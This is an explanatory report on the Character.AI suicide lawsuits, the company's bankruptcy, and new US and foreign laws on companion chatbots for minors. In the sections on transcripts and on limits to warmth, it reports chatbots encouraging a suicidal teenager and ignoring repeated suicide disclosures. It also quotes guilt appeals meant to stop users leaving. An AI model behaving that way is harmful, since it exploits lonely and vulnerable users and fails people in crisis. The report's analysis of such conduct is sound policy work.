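The defendants in Garcia's case argued mainly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims, and that Character.AI is not a product under product-liability law. Google added that it neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in the company and providing it with cloud computing didn't make Google responsible.

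Another possible defence is Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Kentucky argues in advance that the law doesn't apply, because a company's own model produces the chatbot's replies.

On 21 May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to a news report carried by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

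Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that the factual allegations were true and asked whether they could support a legal claim. She didn't decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis "cursory". Eric Goldman, a law professor, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are obviously speech. He also thinks an app's defects can't be separated from its expression, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

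That distinction is clearer for complaints about a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character writes. It is less clear when a character claims to be human, because the alleged defect is then the character's words.

Garcia's case settled before an appeal court could review these questions, and other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling. The speech argument continues in other cases, including a Florida suit that doesn't involve a minor's suicide, described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

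### How many deaths would occur anyway?

So many teenagers use chatbots that some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The expected number is:

expected deaths per year = teenage users × annual suicide rate

About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, and their suicide rate in recent years has been roughly 6 per 100,000. In Pew's 2025 survey, 9% of this age group used Character.AI and 59% used ChatGPT.

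| Product | US users aged 13 to 17 | Expected suicides per year if the product has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 1.9 million | about 110 |
| ChatGPT | 12.4 million | about 740 |

That is about two suicides a week among Character.AI's teenage users and two a day among ChatGPT's, with some teenagers counted twice. A suicide rate of 5 or 7 per 100,000 would lower or raise these totals by about a sixth. Company records give a similar number of users for Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), citing a court notice by state attorneys general, reports over 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025. Some of those accounts may be duplicates or abandoned, and the count excludes minors who claimed to be adults.

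Sewell and Juliana were not casual users, so a stricter comparison would count only daily users. In Robb and Mann's survey, about 18% of teenagers who had used a companion did so daily. If the share were the same for Character.AI, about 20 deaths a year would be expected among its daily users. The number could be higher, because unhappy teenagers are more likely to confide in chatbots.

The deaths of two Character.AI users within four months are therefore not evidence, on their own, that the app raises the risk of suicide. But the calculation doesn't show that the app is harmless either. If Character.AI raised its users' risk by 10%, there would be about 11 more deaths a year. Chance alone would typically move a total of 110 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so one year's figures probably wouldn't reveal that increase, or a protective effect of the same size.

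The number of lawsuits also doesn't measure the number of deaths that chatbots cause. Many parents never see their child's chats, and few bereaved families sue. On the other hand, law firms look for clients. In a press release, Gibbs Mura invites families to call if their child had a mental health crisis and used Character.AI.

Lawsuits also repeat each other. Kentucky's account of the two deaths relies on the families' complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026, so those suits are not eight independent investigations.

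### What a transcript can show

A transcript can show that a chatbot responded badly to a suicidal child even if chatbots have no effect on the overall suicide rate, just as a lifeguard who watches a child struggle and does nothing has failed whatever proportion of swimmers drown.

Kentucky's complaint alleges, citing a *60 Minutes* report, that Juliana mentioned 55 times that she intended to take her own life, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help for her. Character.AI announced a pop-up directing suicidal users to a helpline in October 2024, after both children had died. The timing supports Garcia's claim that the app had no such safeguard when her son used it.

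The last messages in Sewell's case are harder to interpret. He told the character that he could "come home" to it, and it encouraged him. In hindsight, "home" seems to mean death, but the model may only have been continuing a love story. That doesn't excuse the design, since he had expressed suicidal thoughts in earlier chats and a safer system could have taken them into account.

Even a chatbot's clear failure to respond doesn't establish that it caused a death, or that a better reply would have prevented it. Sewell's case also involved a diagnosed mood disorder, trouble at school and the loss of his phone. The app may have caused or worsened some of these problems, as his mother alleges, or he may have turned to it because he was already struggling. Huang and colleagues' study of Chinese pupils found more support for the second pattern, but an average across thousands of pupils can't show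 which explanation is true of Sewell.

Lawyers also choose which messages to quote, so excerpts don't show how the chatbot usually responded. The full record would help, but Garcia, whose lawyers had read her son's final messages, told senators that she hadn't been allowed to see them because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

### Why a settlement doesn't settle the facts

A settlement doesn't prove that a company was at fault, because the company may have good reason to settle even if it expects to win. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of losing $50 million at trial, and the trial itself would cost $5 million. Its expected cost is 0.3 × $50 million + $5 million, or $20 million, so any settlement below that saves money on average. Settling also avoids publicity and keeps internal documents out of open court. Families may settle to avoid years of litigation, so accepting a deal doesn't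 mean they doubted their case.

The January 2026 settlements did not establish whether Character.AI contributed to the deaths, whether its makers were negligent, or whether Google shared responsibility. Kentucky's case could resolve some questions about design and honesty, but the state could win its deception claim without proving that the app caused a death.

### The bankruptcy and the missing records

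Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the company cited high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits, so the bankruptcy isn't an admission of fault or proof that the lawsuits caused the company to fail.

The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform. Its bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both deals need bankruptcy court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.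 Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running.

A bankrupt chatbot startup's proposed sale includes adult users' chat histories. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. The company says the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data. But the states argue that weak age checks probably led the company to record many minors as adults, in which case their chats could be transferred too.

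These records could answer questions that the lawsuits leave open, including basic ones such as how much people use Character.AI. Garcia's testimony cites reports that users average more than two hours a day on the app. Kentucky's complaint gives over 20 million monthly users and over 2 billion minutes of chat a month, which is about 100 minutes per user, or just over three minutes a day. The two-hour figure may describe only people who use the app on a given day, and the company could check this in its logs.

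The logs could also show how often the app offered help when a user wrote about suicide. If it did so 95% of the time, Juliana's experience would look like a rare failure, whereas 5% would mean the safeguards hardly worked. Dated messages would show whether users became distressed before or after their use increased.

Independent researchers could investigate deaths by linking accounts to death records under strict privacy rules. They could then compare users who died with others of the same age who had seemed equally distressed when they joined, and check whether those who died had used the app more heavily or received different replies. This couldn't rule out every other cause, but it would be far more informative than counting lawsuits. It would depend on the records of under-18s, and the company didn't explain what would happen to those records when it announced the sale.

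## Do age limits, reminders and design changes protect lonely users and minors?

Most of the evidence about these measures comes from studies of how people use chatbots, not from trials of the measures. Making chatbots less warm has the best support, since Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased adults' attachment without improving their emotional health. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human have weak support, because most users already know this. Age limits could prevent attachments, but some children will get round them or switch apps, and suddenly losing a companion can hurt people already attached.

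### The main state laws

Laws in California and New York contain most of the measures discussed here. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a similar definition in California's newer law probably covers some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps.

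Governor Gavin Newsom signed that newer law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much stricter ones. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a different kind of law on 28 October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It adds to an earlier New York law on companion chatbots, which AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, dates to November 2025.

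| Law | Takes effect | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | 5 November 2025 | Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Crisis referral for all users; break and not-human reminders every three hours for known minors |
| New York's S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Age checks and a ban on 12 "unsafe" features for minors |
| California's Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Age checks, time limits, parental controls and limits on what chatbots may tell children |

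California's timetable seems to leave a gap in the first half of 2027, when neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law would require companies to give minors break reminders. The text of Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets no delay for deleting SB 243's rules for minors, but the replacement rules don't start until July 2027.

### Age limits and age checks

An age limit is meant to prevent an attachment from forming at all. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Until then, teenagers could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower gradually (Windows Report, *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*). When the chats ended, the company offered minors "Stories", interactive fiction with their favourite characters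 (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*).

Character.AI used a model to identify minors by estimating age from how people use the app and from other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). Any such model will miss some minors and flag some adults. If 100,000 of a million users were minors, a model that identified 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults. A third of the people it flagged would be adults. A stricter setting would catch more minors but make more adults prove their age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban but that the age checks raised questions.

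Whether the ban protected teenagers depends largely on what they did next, and the limited evidence is mixed. Before the ban, stricter filters had led some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study to use Character.AI less, while others had tried similar services. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that children can get round the ban with a false birth date. This evidence doesn't establish how many teenagers stopped, switched services or lied about their age. Character.AI also removed the chats for all minors at once, which left no comparison group of under-18s.

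The new state laws make it harder for companies to take a user's word for their age. In California, a company must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that the phone's operating system will collect the user's age at account setup and send apps one of four age brackets. If nobody checks the age entered, one false birthday could make a child look like an adult to every app on the phone. For people using a browser, California's draft regulations reject self-declared ages and permit methods such as facial analysis or government identification.

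The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets companies accept a user's word about their age only if the user says they are a minor. It also requires companies to offer at least one method of checking age that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Colorado also requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that lawmakers are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media, where they haven't worked. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American technology-policy think tank. Age checks also affect adults, since a lonely 50-year-old in New York who declines one will get the version of the chatbot meant for children.

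### Parental controls, time limits and break prompts

Under Adam's Law, children's accounts will start with push notifications and memory of earlier conversations switched off, though the memory rule is more flexible from age 16. The default time limits will be one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so they also protect children whose parents don't know about the app. By contrast, OpenAI's parental controls, which it added to ChatGPT in September 2025, depend on a parent and teenager linking their accounts.

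Turning off notifications directly addresses messages like those ParentsTogether Action's testers received, in which characters urged a "child" to come back. Turning off memory has less support, as it had no significant effect on most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults.

Adam's Law cites no trial to justify either time limit. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study became more attached while chatting for only five to ten minutes a day, so a child could presumably become attached well within the two-hour limit. The limit would matter far more to the teenager on Reddit who recorded 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. But it applies to each company separately, so a child who has used up two hours on one company's app can open another company's.

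SB 243's break prompts are much weaker than a time limit. If a user known to be a minor keeps chatting, the chatbot must show one at least every three hours, but the user can ignore it. The law cites no trial supporting the three-hour interval, and few conversations are likely to last that long. Dependence may also show up in frequent visits rather than long sessions, as it did in Milton and colleagues' survey. A teenager who opens an app forty times a day for five minutes each time would spend more than three hours on it without seeing a prompt.

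Parental controls also depend on parents using them well. *Children and Screens' AI Social Companions and Youth*, a guide for parents from an American research organisation, advises them not to rely on the controls and to consider prohibiting companions. From 2028 California will require companies to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests should reveal settings that are hard to find, but they won't show whether using those settings reduces dependence.

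### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Lawmakers hope that regularly telling people a chatbot has no feelings will make them less likely to become attached to it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite studies in which people became strongly attached to companions they knew were artificial. Chen and colleagues' interviews with Chinese adults fit these findings well.

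Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could strengthen their attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder might therefore encourage a teenager to say more.

They also worry that someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel lonelier when a notice interrupts to say that it isn't a person. Campos-Castillo suggests that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion can't be reached in this reality might encourage a user to try to leave it through suicide. The evidence offered is the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a desire to join the chatbot. One message can't show that a reminder contributed to that death or would contribute to another.

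The argument that users already know they are talking to a chatbot is stronger, but it doesn't apply to everyone. One man died while trying to meet a Meta chatbot character he believed was real. For such cases, SB 243 separately requires a notice whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how best to word reminders and when to pause them, rather than an end to reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence. Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment with adolescents can't show this effect, because its transparent chatbot was also cooler in tone. A notice at the start of a chat about homework is unlikely to upset anyone, but one that appears every three hours, whatever the user has just written, could interrupt a message about self-harm.

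### Limits on warmth, flattery and guilt

Another approach is to change how the chatbot behaves. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing the following with children:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest or claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support
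- praising the child out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as a way to maintain the relationship.

New York's list overlaps with this one but is often stricter. It bars flattery altogether, as well as emotional appeals, personal opinions and any suggestion of a personal relationship between the chatbot and the child. A chatbot also can't ask unprompted questions about a child's emotions or use personal information from an earlier session. The character that remembers a maths exam and asks how it went would probably break the law if the user were 15.

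Kirk and colleagues' trial supports limiting how warm chatbots are with adults, but applying its results to minors is an extrapolation. Restricting flattery also makes sense, because sycophantic replies influenced Cheng and colleagues' participants whether or not the tone was friendly.

The rules should also cover many of the chatbot replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues audited. "I exist solely for you, remember?" is an emotional appeal, and "No, you're not going" discourages a break. The tactic that kept people longest, having the character mention "one more thing", is harder to classify because it makes no claim about feelings and doesn't tell the child to stay. A company could argue that the character was just making conversation.

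Neither list bans training a chatbot to increase engagement. New York comes closest, by prohibiting replies that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could apparently still train a chatbot to prolong conversations, as long as the safety guardrails still worked. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 243 that might have gone further, by requiring reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

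Critics think New York's list covers too much. Its definition includes almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, except tools confined to purposes such as customer service. The Business Council, a business lobby, predicted in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would in effect ban minors from useful educational tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a maths tutor that tells a struggling pupil "good question" could be encouraging or flattering them.

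Supporters, including Common Sense Media in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), want the law to stop chatbots from simulating companionship, whatever the product is called. Neugnot-Cerioli's expert synthesis also supports focusing on behaviour, because a general-purpose chatbot can become a companion in private. That matters because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI. McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules.

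### Crisis referral

SB 243 bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for suicidal users of any age, including referral to a crisis line. The case for this rule doesn't depend on any theory of attachment, since a suicidal child needs help whether or not the chatbot contributed to their distress.

When a company concludes that a child is in imminent danger, Adam's Law also requires it to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to contact a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's text allows them to choose the crisis-line option instead.

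There are good reasons not to alert a parent every time. A child may be suicidal because of what happens at home, and the law excludes notifications that would risk serious harm to the child. Teenagers might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to alert their parents. Most of McBain and colleagues' respondents who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so some teenagers who stopped could lose their only chance of being given a helpline number.

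From July 2027, companies must report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The total will be hard to interpret, because a company that reports 10,000 referrals might have detected nearly every suicidal user or missed most of them, and the figure won't show whether anyone called. The records that Adam's Law requires may be more useful. If a company knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep, for at least three years, the messages that indicate the danger.

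New York's limit on memory could conflict with this aim. As written, it bars a chatbot from using what a child revealed about their mental health in an earlier session, and it states no exception for safety. If a child described a suicide plan on Monday and on Tuesday wrote only that they wanted to "come home", the chatbot would have to respond without taking the plan into account. California avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety.

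### Steering users towards people

Under Adam's Law, chatbots may not discourage children from taking their worries to a professional or a suitable adult, and New York bars chatbots from encouraging secrecy or isolation. Neither rule requires a chatbot to suggest that a child having an ordinary bad day talk to a friend.

In June 2025, the American Psychological Association called for healthy boundaries when AI simulates relationships with adolescents. That November, it advised people not to use chatbots and wellness apps as substitutes for a qualified mental health professional. Both recommendations are professional judgement, as is Neugnot-Cerioli's synthesis, in which experts had more confidence in chatbots that have a clear purpose and support a teenager's life offline.

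The peer-texting trial and the experiment on rehearsing difficult conversations are some evidence that steering users towards other people could work, but in both the researchers set the task. A lonely teenager who reads "Have you thought of talking to a friend?" may have no friend to talk to, and might take the suggestion as a rejection. Specific help, such as helping the teenager write a message to a cousin they already like, is more likely to work.

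### Federal and foreign rules

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors in the United States and make it a crime for companies' chatbots to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that chatbots would also have to tell users of all ages that they aren't human and have no professional credentials.

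The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June (ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, 2026). The House passed its own package on children's online safety that month (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). At the end of October, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

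The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement and what they do to protect children. Such orders can produce information that outside researchers can't get, but they don't require companies to change their products.

Several other governments regulate chatbots under broader laws:

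- **European Union:** The AI Act prohibits AI that manipulates people, or exploits their vulnerability due to age, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A guilt appeal that delays a goodbye by 40 seconds would probably fall short of that threshold.
- **United Kingdom:** The Online Safety Act requires many services to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that this can include chatbots that users create and share. The duties concern content such as encouragement of self-harm more than emotional dependence.
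- **Australia:** Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content from children. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, also publishes a guide to Character.AI that tells families about the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors.

China deals with dependence more directly. Its draft rules of December 2025 required apps to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. They also prohibited apps from obstructing users who wanted to leave. A ban on services that lead to emotional dependence followed in July 2026 and applies to adults as well as children.

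### Sudden withdrawal and the case for strict limits

Keeping minors away from companions can be justified without proof that the apps harm most children. If warmth does as little for children's well-being as it did for adults', the average child would lose little by having a plainer chatbot. Not offering companions to children at all also leaves fewer ways for protections to fail than setting rules about individual replies. Those rules are hard to enforce because a model can phrase a guilt appeal in endless ways. Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers sometimes failed when testers switched from text to voice.

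ITIF objects that the GUARD Act would restrict free speech and stop parents from deciding whether their children can use companion chatbots. The Act's definition of a companion includes chatbots that show empathy or provide emotional support, and ITIF argues that some of these can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. Teenagers with the fewest alternatives may lose the most, such as a gay 16-year-old in a small town who has come out only to a chatbot. But a ban on companions could be written to let that teenager keep using an assistant that answers questions kindly and doesn't claim to love them.

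A stronger objection is that a ban could hurt children who already have a companion chatbot. Adults grieved when Luka changed Replika overnight, and much smaller changes to Character.AI upset some teenagers. The most attached children would probably be hurt most, and they may also have the least support.

This is mainly an argument about how to remove access, and it doesn't apply to children who have never used a companion. Lawmakers could close companion apps to new users under 18 immediately and give existing ones time to stop. Character.AI gave teenagers almost four weeks' notice and planned to reduce their daily limit in stages, which was gentler than Luka's overnight change. It isn't known whether four weeks is long enough. For a 14-year-old who talks to a character for hours every night, a shrinking time limit may only postpone the loss if they have no one to talk to when access ends.
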